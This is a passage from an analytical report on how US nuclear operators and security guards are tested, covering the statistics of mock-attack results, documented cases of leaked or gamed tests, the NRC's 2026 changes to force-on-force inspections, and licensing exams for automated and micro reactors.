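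They would also need many emergencies. Suppose that operators with scores in the lower half make a serious error in 15 percent of emergencies, and those in the upper half in 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 690 emergencies for each group, or nearly 1,400 altogether. If each of America's 94 or so power reactors had one emergency shutdown a year, collecting that many would take about 15 years. Several operators respond to each emergency together, so the researchers would also have trouble deciding whose score to use.

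Without such numbers, the NRC relies heavily on experience. It grades flaws in how a licensee runs the annual operating test as Green because, it says, such flaws have not disqualified many operators or crews, or led to actual errors in the plant. That is some reassurance, but serious errors are rare at plants with good exams and probably also at plants with mediocre ones, so a long period without accidents is weak evidence that a plant's exams are good.

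The NRC's method for estimating human error suggests that an exam score should only partly predict how operators perform in a real event. The method uses eight factors, which the NRC listed after Robinson: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, the design of the controls, procedures, fitness for duty, and the organisation of work. An exam most directly measures the effect of training. It can reproduce the real controls and procedures and add some time pressure, but the operators will normally be rested and risk nothing worse than failing the test. The NRC considered stress, complexity, and experience and training the main difficulties at Robinson, and an exam reproduces at least the first two imperfectly.

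Equally qualified people also perform very differently on the same problem. Three of Brunswick's four crews failed in May 1990, and one passed. In Schroeder and colleagues' surprise stall, pilots lost about 600 feet on average in two of the three versions of the simulated aircraft. In the third version, one pilot lost nearly 1,700 feet and one rolled the aircraft through 90 degrees. Some of this spread came from differences between the versions, but pilots flying the same version also differed considerably.

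These differences limit what a regulator can learn by watching a sample of crews. The requalification exam has an advantage here over emergency exercises and mock attacks because every licensed operator has to take it.

### How much can a few results show?

Even a perfectly realistic test leaves uncertainty if people take it only a few times. This is clearest in the force-on-force exercises, because each has a simple outcome and the NRC holds so few. In 2025 guards lost two of 33 outright, or 6 percent, but the true failure rate could have been much higher or lower.

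A 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. To find the upper end, suppose that guards fail any given exercise with probability *p* and that the exercises are independent. The chance of two or fewer failures in 33 is then

(1 − *p*)³³ + 33*p*(1 − *p*)³² + 528*p*²(1 − *p*)³¹

The three terms are the chances of no failures, exactly one and exactly two. (There are 528 ways to choose two exercises out of 33.) The sum falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 20 percent, so two or fewer failures would be very unlikely at a higher rate. The chance of two or more failures falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.7 percent. The 2025 results are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 to 20 percent.

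That calculation assumes that all the sites are equally good and that the exercises are independent. But most inspections had two exercises with the same defence plan, so a weakness that caused one failure could easily cause another. In the extreme case where both exercises at a site always had the same result, the 33 exercises would give only as much information as 18 independent ones. If two of the 18 sites failed, the interval would widen to about 1 to 35 percent. The interval also changes if the one marginal exercise is counted as a failure, since three failures in 33 give about 2 to 24 percent.

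More years of data make the estimate much more precise. The NRC reported eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025. If it held about 280 exercises in that time, the failure rate was about 3 percent, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 1 to 6 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that guards across the country usually win these exercises.

It is much weaker evidence about any one plant. A plant that has one exercise every three years will have three in nine years. If its guards fail with probability *f*, they win all three with probability (1 − *f*)³. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

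*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

A plant whose guards would lose 63 percent of exercises still has a one-in-twenty chance of winning all three held over nine years. At a loss rate of 60 percent, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. The NRC's decision to halve the number of exercises greatly affects the 63 percent limit.

| Exercises per inspection | Exercises in nine years | Failure rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a perfect record |
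|---|---|---|
| Three (until 2014) | 9 | 28 percent |
| Two (as in 2025) | 6 | 39 percent |
| One (under the 2026 changes) | 3 | 63 percent |

To show by this method that a plant's failure rate was below 10 percent, the NRC would need to see the plant win 29 exercises in a row, which would take 87 years at one exercise every three years. Even over nine years, guards may leave and the licensee may change its defence plan, so the first result may not reflect the plant's current defences.

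A plant with three wins is very unlikely to have a loss rate as high as the 63 percent limit, because few plants do. Suppose five plants in every 100 would lose 60 percent of exercises and the other 95 would lose 3 percent. A weak plant would win three in a row 6.4 percent of the time, and a strong plant 91 percent of the time. Only about one in 270 plants with three wins would be weak, compared with one in 20 among all plants. But nearly all the confidence in this example comes from assuming that weak plants are rare and very weak. If the weak plants would lose 30 percent of exercises instead, about one in 50 plants with three wins would be weak. A regulator would find it hard to tell from the national figures which of these two situations was real.

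The same arithmetic applies to operators. A crew that would fail one scenario in five has a 64 percent chance of passing the two in its annual test. But evaluators see much more than whether the crew passes, including how it communicates and how close it came to missing a critical task. Inspectors watching a mock attack can also find a gap in the defences even if the guards win. These observations are the best argument for the NRC's plan to put less weight on the outcome of each exercise and more on the weaknesses it reveals.

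These intervals account only for chance variation. They estimate how often guards would lose in further exercises of the same type, with the same notice and the same limits on the attackers. In the 1990s, plants that strengthened their defences before the exercise lost less than half as often as plants that did not. If preparation caused even part of that gap, more exercises on known dates would give the NRC a more precise estimate only of how guards perform when they expect an attack.

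## How are these tests gamed, and does it matter who runs them?

People who know the date of a test have time to prepare for it. Some have also read the test in advance, and others have been graded by colleagues who had a reason to pass them. Each problem needs its own remedy. Keeping the test's contents secret stops people from reading it early, but doesn't stop a plant from bringing in extra guards for the week. An outside examiner can correct lenient grading, but may not notice that the crew has already seen the scenario.

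### Leaked tests

The best-documented leaks happened at Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium. It belongs to the US Energy Department (DOE), so the NRC does not oversee it, but its guards also have to defeat mock attackers. On 26 June 2003 they won all four of their mock battles, although computer simulations had predicted that they would clearly lose two, and the site's manager became suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before.

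The two guards denied that this had affected their actions or the directions they gave others. The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but the inspectors watched the simulations, saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way, and judged the results tainted.

They also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Oak Ridge. Several said that managers had leaked exercise plans as far back as the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would hit, what their target was, and whether they would use a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the exact number of attackers about three weeks ahead. Some guards had also disabled the laser sensors that register hits, by removing the batteries or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

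No documents supported this testimony. Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied leaking anything. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the exercises also targeted, so a guard could mistake good training for a leak. That may account for some of the stories, but it doesn't explain how guards could know the number of attackers.

In August 2012, after a security breach at Y-12, DOE headquarters sent its own inspectors to examine the guards. The night before a knowledge test, one inspector found a copy of it in his escort's patrol vehicle. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had emailed the test to the contractor that ran the site, asking it to check the questions for accuracy. The contractor forwarded it to the company that supplied the guards, where an officer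 sent it to the shift captains as a study aid. His message warned that it "would not be a good idea" to leave copies lying around or for a guard to have one in hand during an audit. The guard company's staff all denied meaning to cheat. The inspector general's office had no direct evidence against them, but doubted their accounts.

Headquarters had involved the contractor because DOE officials at its sites often lacked the detailed knowledge to check such questions. This problem is hard to avoid when outside examiners need the tested organisation's help to write a good test, because they have to show it the questions.

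A much larger group cheated at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, on the monthly proficiency test for officers who stand ready to launch nuclear missiles. At a briefing published by the Defense Department (2014), Air Force leaders said 100 officers had been implicated, either for sharing answers or for knowing about it and staying silent. An internal investigation had reviewed 88 of the cases and upheld the allegations in 79. Four officers at the centre of the cheating had sent answers by phone, and it may have begun as early as November 2011.

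The pass mark was 90 percent. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the missile force, said that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. They wanted to score 100 because commanders gave the scores great weight and sometimes decided promotions by them alone. Wilson could hardly be certain that every officer would have passed, since a score obtained with leaked answers doesn't show what the person knew. But the motive is believable, and it means that people may cheat on a test even when nearly all of them would pass honestly.

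All three leaks came to light partly by luck. In 2003 the Y-12 guards won mock attacks that a computer simulation had predicted they would lose, and in 2012 an inspector happened to ride in a vehicle that had the test in it. At Malmstrom, investigators found the answers on officers' phones while looking into suspected drug offences. By then the cheating had gone on for up to two years and involved dozens of people, apparently none of whom had reported it. A short list of known leaks at civilian nuclear plants is therefore weak evidence that leaks there are rare.

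One case on that list is Cooper, a plant in Nebraska. The NRC found that the licensee had used an improper process to validate the written requalification exams it gave between 20 June and 27 July 2000. Validating an exam means trying out the questions beforehand, so some people on site already know them. NRC's *EA-01-298* (2002), the enforcement letter, classified the finding as White, 20 months after the last exam. Exams that the NRC runs itself are also vulnerable. NRC records describe an investigation into whether a requalification exam that the agency had scheduled for 5 August 1991 may have been compromised that July. The investigation ended in a notice of violation.

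### Extra guards for the exercise

In the 1990s, nearly all licensees used the advance notice of a mock attack to add guards. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) cites an NRC official who said that plants used more guards than their security plans called for in 52 of the first 55 evaluations. Those plants exceeded their plans by 80 percent on average.

The extra guards could leave the next day. The NRC could not object, because it could hold a licensee only to its security plan, which did not mention them. The results therefore measured a defence that existed mainly for the exercise.

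GAO found that only 11 of the 80 evaluation reports mentioned extra guards, although 52 of the evaluations had them. It also found that plants that strengthened their defences lost far less often than the rest. But GAO counted only 45 plants as having prepared, so at least seven of the evaluations with extra guards must belong to the other group. If the extra guards helped, the gap between the two groups probably understates how much preparation mattered.

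The NRC ran only eight evaluations between its ban on adding defences for an exercise and the suspension of the programme, too few to show whether the ban changed the results. DOE let its sites strengthen their defences for an exercise, but the additions then became part of the site's security plan, so a site that hired more guards for the test would have to keep them. Inspectors returned to check that the additions were still there.

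Even that rule doesn't cover people a site already employs. Some guards at Oak Ridge told the DOE Office of Inspector General that managers had replaced less prepared guards with the best ones before an exercise. They also said managers had armed people who normally covered for absent colleagues and held them on stand-by, which could add six or seven defenders to a shift. Wackenhut said it had dealt with the stand-by problem by taking a "snapshot" of where the guards were at a given moment and starting the exercise with people in those positions. This is an easy way to test the shift actually on duty.

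Licensees have also arranged crews to suit the test. When the NRC still ran requalification exams, crews were commonly made up of operators whose six-year licences were about to expire, according to an industry commenter in NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994). The examiners then watched a crew that might never have worked together. Inspectors later found a plant that almost always ran with two reactor operators on a crew but used three on some of its exam crews. The licensee did this to get through the exam with fewer scenarios, but the third operator probably made the scenarios easier too.

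Preparation does not always distort a test's results. An operator who studies for an exam still knows some of the material a month later, and GAO accepted that preparing for a mock attack gave licensees a chance to find and fix security gaps. A regulator needs to know how much of the preparation lasts after the inspectors leave.

### Grading one's own staff

Lenient grading is hard to document because a generous pass looks the same in the records as a deserved one. The clearest numbers come from plants' assessments of their own security. Licensees reported to the NRC every quarter on their security equipment, staff screening and drug testing. According to GAO, none of the country's 104 plants identified a security problem from 2001 through the first half of 2003.

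NRC inspectors recorded 72 security violations in 2000 and 2001. At one plant, a guard slept on duty for more than half an hour. At another, guards let several people in without a physical search after two detectors found metal in their clothing. A regulator that relied on the licensees' quarterly reports would have had a much better impression of the plants than its own inspectors did, partly because the guidelines told licensees to report only the most serious problems.

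The NRC was also lenient. It treated all 72 violations as "non-cited", so the licensees did not have to reply in writing and inspectors did not routinely check the remedy. The plant with the sleeping guard kept its official rating of "meeting security objectives". An examiner from outside the company may be lenient for different reasons, such as wanting to avoid disputes or paperwork.

There are fewer figures for operators. NRC's *Integrity of the Requalification Examinations* (1983) described a senior plant official who certified that an operator had completed requalification, when the operator had handed in another person's answers to some questions. Brunswick's own assessments missed the weaknesses that NRC examiners then found. But evaluators at the plant in Washington state were evidently willing to fail many of their colleagues, even though the result brought a finding.

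### What happened when licensees took over the operators' exam?

From 1987, every licensed operator had to pass an exam run by the NRC at least once in each six-year licence. The NRC ended this requirement in March 1994 and switched to inspecting the exams that licensees gave. Of the 42 comments it received on the idea, 36 were in favour.

The agency mainly argued that its examiners were repeating work licensees already did well. The pass rate for individual operators had risen from 83 percent when the exams began to 91 percent in 1991. The NRC had judged ten of the first 79 training programmes unsatisfactory, but only six of the next 120. In a trial in late 1991, NRC examiners and licensees' evaluators graded the same crews independently, and their results agreed.

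The trial is good evidence that the evaluators knew how to grade, but weaker evidence of how they would grade alone, because they knew that NRC examiners were assessing the same crews.

The NRC also argued that inspectors could find problems sooner than examiners. When operators failed, the cause was usually their training. Two-thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had significant problems with the plant's emergency procedures, and some licensees had not retrained their operators after revising those procedures. An inspector could discover that by looking at the training programme, whereas the exam schedule depended on whose licences were coming up for renewal. Finding problems sooner was probably the best reason for the change. The savings were modest, at about $1.45 million a year for the NRC and $1.24 million for all licensees together.

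Vermont and Illinois objected to the NRC's plan to give up its exams. Vermont said the exams had enabled the NRC to detect the unsatisfactory programme at Vermont Yankee, the state's only nuclear plant. The NRC replied that its new inspections would have found the problems too. Illinois doubted that licensees would maintain the quality of their training without the incentive of a periodic independent test. It proposed keeping an outside exam every six years and giving it to all operators at the same time, which would also have stopped early crews from passing on the questions.

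The NRC kept the power to run an exam "for cause". The grounds it listed were an ineffective training programme, operational problems caused largely by operator error, a poor plant operations rating due to the operators, and allegations of serious training deficiencies.

A year after the change, NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995) summarised more than 50 inspections. Most of the weaknesses were in the exams rather than the grading, so an evaluator could grade a weak exam honestly and still pass everyone. Some scenarios contained critical tasks that were impossible to fail, and some job performance measures consisted of pushing one button. Several written exams and operating tests were so basic that they tested only memory. Some plants changed their scenarios so little between exams that the malfunctions, their order and the correct responses stayed essentially the same.

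At some plants, evaluators looked only at whether the crew completed its critical tasks, so they missed individuals who needed retraining. Other plants did little to keep operators apart during exams or to check the results for signs that the exam had leaked.

The NRC did not say how many plants had each weakness, and it did not consider any plant bad enough to justify taking back the exam. The inspections began in January 1993, more than a year before the new rule took effect, so they do not prove that the transfer made exams worse. They show that inspectors could recognise a poor exam without giving one themselves, as the agency had told Vermont. On this evidence the transfer was a reasonable decision, as long as experienced inspectors keep reading the exams and watching crews take them.

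### Who writes, runs and grades each test

Since then, licensees have also gained a role in the exam for a first licence. NRC's *Licensed Operator Examination Requirements* lets them write, supervise and grade the written exam, and write the operating test that the NRC uses to judge applicants. During the pilot, the agency warned in *Information Notice No. 98-15* that this change increased the risk of accidental or deliberate leaks, because people at the plant had access to more of the exam for longer.

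| Test | Who writes it | Who runs it | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam for a first licence | Licensee or NRC | Licensee for the written exam, NRC for the operating test | The same |
| Requalification exam | Licensee | Licensee | Licensee, with NRC inspections |
| Full emergency exercise | Licensee | Licensee | Licensee first, then the NRC; FEMA judges outside authorities |
| Mock attack, to 2025 | NRC, with the mock adversary force | NRC | NRC |
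| Mock attack, 2026 to 2028 | NRC chooses the targets and type of attack; licensee may write the rest | NRC | NRC, without pass or fail labels |
| Mock attack, after 2028 | To be settled in a plan due by June 2028 | Licensee | NRC observes |

Until 2026, the mock attack was the only one of these tests that the NRC wrote, ran and judged itself.

### The 2026 decision on mock attacks

In 2018 the NRC's commissioners asked for a programme with one force-on-force exercise run by the NRC and one run by the licensee while NRC inspectors watched. They approved it in 2024, and it began on 1 January 2026. A month later, NRC staff recommended going back to two NRC-run exercises in a single visit and no longer observing a licensee's exercise. They also proposed to stop labelling the results and to let licensees help write the scenarios.

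On 2 April the commissioners accepted the last two proposals but kept one exercise of each kind, according to the NRC's record of the decision. They also went further than the staff had recommended by ending NRC-run mock attacks after the current three-year cycle. The NRC will instead observe a single exercise that the licensee runs.

Until then, licensees can choose to take a larger part. The NRC will choose the target sets, the routes of attack and which features of the design-basis threat to include. The licensee will use these to write a detailed scenario, an account of the attackers' mission and a plan for the controllers, which the NRC will review and approve. The staff expected most licensees, and perhaps all, to choose the larger role.

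#### Learning, realism and cost

Supporters of the change think people learn more when they aren't defending a score. Jeremy Groom, who was acting director of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that without the labels both sides would think more about what they could gain from the exercise and less about who won. The Nuclear Energy Institute and its members told the agency that the change would produce "a more constructive oversight model".

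Malmstrom gives this argument some independent support. Air Force leaders concluded that fear of failure had kept officers there from identifying and correcting their weaknesses, and they decided to put less emphasis on perfect scores. But they also wanted more field evaluations and a clearer separation between training and testing. A licensee that writes and runs the exercise the NRC uses to assess its guards would be combining training with testing.

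Groom also expected the scenarios to become more realistic, because licensees "know their facilities better than we do". They very likely do, and the staff suggested that licensees might explore conditions that the exercises had not traditionally tested. But licensees could just as easily use that knowledge to avoid awkward scenarios, and a licensee that finds a weak point in its own defences has a reason to fix it quietly before the exercise.

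Saving staff time is a better argument for shorter inspections than for letting licensees write the scenarios. The old inspection had two exercises and took 393 hours. The staff's version, also with two exercises, would take about 208 hours if the NRC wrote the scenarios and 144 if the licensee did. That 64-hour difference, over about 18 inspections a year, adds up to about 1,150 hours nationwide, a little more than half of one full-time job. Most of the reduction from 393 hours comes from the NRC spending less time on planning, whoever writes the scenarios.

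Nuclear News gave a larger figure for the mock attacks, a fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, but that figure covers all security inspections at a plant. The NRC expects the revised security programme to use about half as many resources as before, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

The remaining reason is good past results. Guards have won most of the recent exercises, and the NRC said it had considered 25 years of experience. Illinois's 1993 objection applies here too, because licensees achieved those results while they expected the NRC to come every three years with attackers it had approved.

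Companies disagreed on some details. Some saw the staff's plan for two NRC-run exercises as a step backwards that increased oversight. Others preferred to have both exercises in one visit because it was more efficient.

#### Conflict of interest and weaker scenarios

The staff were fairly open about the drawbacks of their own proposals. The quality of scenarios could vary from plant to plant. Writing the scenarios might cause new disputes between licensees and the NRC, although the staff had hoped to reduce them. People could conclude that licensees were less accountable for correcting weaknesses, since a lost exercise would no longer bring a violation. They could also doubt the independence of a test that the licensee had helped to design. The staff described these last two mainly as problems of perception, which is too mild, because a licensee that designs its own test has a conflict of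 interest even if nobody perceives it.

The staff answered that the NRC would still review and approve every scenario. That is a serious safeguard while the NRC also chooses the targets and runs the exercise. It would be much weaker after 2028, and the staff had not recommended that step.

Edwin Lyman predicts that the result will be a "stage-managed event", like professional wrestling, in which the NRC passively watches plant managers and their staff. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he says the Nuclear Energy Institute has pushed for years to replace the inspections with self-inspections. His description goes somewhat beyond what the commissioners decided. They have not yet settled how much of a licensee's exercise the NRC will control, and Groom said the agency would still choose the target.

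But the wrestling comparison shows why a mock attack is riskier to hand over than an operator's exam. A simulator responds to a mistake the same way whoever runs it, so an inspector who has read the scenario knows how hard it is. The difficulty of a mock attack also depends on how clever the attackers are and how hard they try. An attacker who takes the obvious route or hesitates at a door can make a demanding scenario easy, and an observer may not be able to tell.

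The commissioners expect plants to move away from the laser equipment and mock adversary forces used in NRC-run exercises, and told the staff to look for unintended consequences. If licensees choose the attackers again after 2028, as they did in the 1990s, the NRC will need a way to ensure the attackers want to win. For instance, it could require attackers from another company and pay them a bonus for reaching the target.

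#### Would the NRC notice a decline?

The commissioners told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if it saw significant declines in performance. With so few exercises, a decline could easily go unnoticed. If guards now lose 3 percent of exercises and the NRC watches 54 in a three-year cycle, it would expect to see them lose one or two. Five or more losses would be a clear warning, since without a decline that would happen in only about 2 percent of cycles. But even if guards became three times as likely to lose, the NRC would still see fewer than five losses in nearly half of cycles.

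That calculation assumes that someone counts the losses, which will be harder without labels, and that the attackers try as hard as before. Inspectors could also notice a decline in other ways, such as by seeing the same weakness at several plants. But the 1994 rule is a better model because it listed the circumstances in which the NRC might take back an operator exam. A similar list for mock attacks would fit well in the plan the staff must send to the commissioners by June 2028.

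#### What does the 2005 law require?

Lyman argues that the conflicts of interest violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. Under the 2005 law, the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations" that include force-on-force exercises, and must mitigate conflicts of interest "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate".

This gives the NRC considerable discretion. It has to conduct the evaluation, but the passage doesn't explicitly require it to run the exercise that forms part of it. It has to mitigate conflicts of interest but not necessarily eliminate them, and it decides how much mitigation is necessary. A court might well accept an arrangement in which inspectors approve the scenario, vet the attackers and watch closely. The argument that the change breaks the law would be much stronger if the NRC only watched, because the agency would then have created a conflict of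 interest without doing much to reduce it. Whether the arrangement is legal therefore depends largely on the plan due in 2028.

On 23 June 2026 the NRC (2026) also announced a proposal to replace many detailed security requirements with performance-based standards, which set the result a plant must achieve and let the licensee choose how to achieve it. It planned to take public comments for 30 days. The announcement covers security and drug testing. Although it doesn't mention force-on-force exercises, the proposal would make them more important. An inspector can check a detailed rule by counting cameras or measuring a fence, but a mock attack is the most direct way to check whether an unfamiliar defence can stop attackers. If both changes go ahead, licensees will have more freedom to design their defences and more control over the exercise that tests them.

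## What is left to test when automation does most of the work?

Operators at today's large plants take exams that focus on actions they must take to keep the plant safe, such as starting the second boron pump when the first stops. Each time designers automate one of those actions, there is less to test, and operators lose some of the practice that kept them ready for the remaining actions.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the job that remains can be harder than the old one. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever tasks they can. Operators get the rest, which in a process plant often means dealing with abnormal conditions.

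Those conditions are rare, so operators seldom practise for them. Bainbridge used the example of moving a process to a new level by hand. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and keeps correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do this may perform like a novice again. Something has probably gone wrong by the time that person takes over, so the task calls for more skill than usual.

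Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from automation has to act first and work out the state of the plant later.

Watching the automation is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they mean. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

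Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. Operators at one automated plant evidently wanted the practice, since managers had to stay through the night shift to stop them switching the process to manual. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training, which owners who automated to save on staff are unlikely to welcome.

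### Which skills fade?

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with few measurements. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested some of the same ideas on 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The researchers put them in a simulator and took away the automation piece by piece. Another 747 pilot sat beside them and carried out routine requests, but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

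The pilots could still fly by hand. They flew with the autopilot, then steered manually while a computer showed them which way to steer, then flew without either aid. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying without both aids at work. Even so, the pilots made few serious errors, and in most comparisons the level of automation made no significant difference.

The exception came when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. Pilots who steered by hand but left the throttle on automatic strayed from their assigned speed 12 times out of 32, compared with twice out of 32 when they controlled everything themselves. For the arrival, where the differences were not significant, Casner and colleagues suspected that the automatic throttle, or the pilots' understanding of it, was the cause. A control room exam that switches off all the automation could therefore miss the harder case,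 in which part of it is still running.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. The researchers made them navigate without the flight computer, then gave them three instrument failures and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have identified the failures.

| Task | Pilots who failed |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
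| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning when every airspeed reading was wrong | 15 of 16 |

Only one of the 16 pilots navigated the whole route without a significant error. With one exception, the pilots noticed every instrument failure and said so, but they had trouble working out what had failed and what to do about it. Eleven checked the faulty altimeter against another instrument, and seven of those still drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude.

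About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner proposes that pilots keep these skills as long as they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers is weak evidence for it.

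A bigger limitation of the study is that nobody had tested the same pilots before they spent years with automation, so some may never have been good at these tasks. A 1971 experiment that Casner's team describes partly fills this gap. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. The two studies found a similar pattern despite their quite different designs.

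Reactor operators work in larger crews than pilots and rely more on written procedures, which may protect them from some of this. But their work also includes both practised actions, such as starting a pump, and diagnosis, such as working out why the water level is falling. If diagnosis fades faster, a plant that lets its operators handle the controls occasionally but leaves diagnosis to software would be maintaining the skill that needs less practice. An exam for those operators should put more weight on full scenarios with misleading instruments than on single tasks from a checklist.

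Practice also has to be the right kind. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have used only a few familiar failures, which fits what they found a year earlier about standard emergency drills.

### Exams for reactors that need less from people

At a reactor that shuts itself down and removes its heat without a pump or an operator, few operator actions, perhaps none, would affect safety enough to count as critical tasks. The exam for today's large plants would be hard to run there because every scenario is supposed to contain two critical tasks.

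The NRC addressed this in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new commercial reactors. Part 53 ties the type of operator licence to how much the plant depends on people to limit the harm from an accident. According to *New Regulatory Frameworks*, a presentation by the Nuclear Energy Institute's Jon Facemire (2026), Congress had given the agency until the end of 2027 to write the rules. The agency finished them in 2026.

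If the plant does depend on them, the NRC licenses each operator individually, under rules in the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*. If it does not, the rules class it as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" and its staff can be "generally licensed". A general licence covers a class of people, so individuals don't have to apply to the NRC. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out how the plant's licensee must test these operators.

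| | Individually licensed | Generally licensed |
|---|---|---|
| First exam | NRC approves each exam, then runs it or lets the licensee run it | Licensee runs it under a programme that the NRC has approved |
| Requalification exam | At least every 24 months | At an interval the licensee proposes |
| Results | Licensee sends the NRC a summary | Licensee keeps records for inspectors |
| Waivers | NRC may waive the first exam | Licensee may waive exams, within its approved programme |

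In both categories, the NRC can send someone to watch, and anyone who fails requalification must come off duty until they have retrained and passed. This removal requirement is stricter than the rule for existing plants, under which the NRC "may" require more training. The simulator rule is also stricter, requiring an up-to-date model of the reactor's fuel even for requalification exams.

NRC oversight of exam results is weaker for generally licensed operators. At existing plants, the NRC checks the failure rates after every round of exams. The rule for generally licensed operators does not require the licensee to send in any results, so inspectors would have to search the licensee's files to find a year with many failures.

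#### Choosing what to put in the exam

The licensee also decides what its exam should contain, subject to NRC approval. Under the NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for the staff who review these programmes, the licensee first analyses the jobs at its plant and lists the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. It then chooses which of these to test and how. The NRC expects the exams to be smaller than today's because these plants should rely less on their operators.

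To choose, the licensee may ask experts to rate each task by how often it comes up, how difficult and important it is, and how much risk it involves. This is sensible, but a careless way of combining the ratings could remove exactly the tasks that Bainbridge was worried about. Suppose that experts use a five-point scale and the licensee tests every task with an average of at least 3.5:

| Task | Frequency | Difficulty | Importance | Risk | Average |
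|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change power during normal running | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Diagnose a failure of the passive cooling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 |

The exam includes the routine task rather than the rare one because the rare task's low frequency outweighs its difficulty. The experts might well rate the cooling failure as a moderate risk, since the design doesn't rely on anyone to respond to it.

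The guidance offers some protection against this. A licensee that uses cutoff scores should explain them and list what it has left out. Its list of skills must also cover the automatic and passive safety systems and any actions operators take to back them up. A reviewer who knew what to look for could catch the problem in the example, but the guidance doesn't specify how much of the exam should cover those backup actions.

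The rule also requires exams to be "valid and reliable". Reliability means consistent scoring, which a licensee can check. Validity is harder to establish, because it means that people who pass can do the job, and a plant where operators almost never have to intervene produces almost no events to compare with their scores.

### The microreactor proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risk. Their output would range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and some would fit in shipping containers. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) divides the reactors into "operator-dependent" and "operator-independent" plants.

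To qualify for Part 57, a design must keep the radiation dose to anyone outside the plant's boundary at or below 1 rem in a broad range of accidents, according to *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, an NRC presentation by Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026). A patient gets about that much from an abdominal CT scan. If the design can meet this limit without any action by the operators, the plant is operator-independent and they can work under a general licence.

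Tests for generally licensed operators would be lighter than under Part 53. The NRC would still approve the exam programme, but no longer the training programme. There would be no separate annual operating test and written exam, and no medical requirement. A full replica of the control room would be optional for both types of plant, so a licensee could use a partial simulator or the plant itself. Each year the licensee would send the NRC a list of its generally licensed operators.

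The NRC acknowledges that at some of these plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to adjust the reactor by hand. Each licensee would therefore have to design its own programme to keep operators proficient and to restore their proficiency if it lapsed.

Operators must still be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand, and in an emergency they could depart from the conditions of the plant's licence to protect the public. The NRC doesn't expect them to play any part in the plant's safety functions, but it wants somebody to have this authority because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". So the people with the lightest exam would have wide discretion in situations nobody had foreseen. This is the arrangement Bainbridge described, though it is easier to defend here because the stakes would be lower than at a large plant.

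#### Remote and autonomous operation

The proposal would also let applicants include features that allow reactors to run autonomously or be operated from off site, according to an NRC summary. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors, Power Magazine reported. The proposed rule would require counts of certain nuclear fuel at least once every six months at plants "without personnel on site".

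It would also permit "load following", in which a reactor automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. The present rules forbid this. A licensee would need safeguards to keep such signals from endangering the reactor, but these could be automatic, without an operator watching.

A crew exam makes little sense for one person supervising ten reactors from another state. An exam for that job would obviously test whether the person notices which reactor needs attention, and what happens when two need it at once or the connection fails. The NRC asked for public comments by 15 June on subjects including remote and autonomous operation, according to *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

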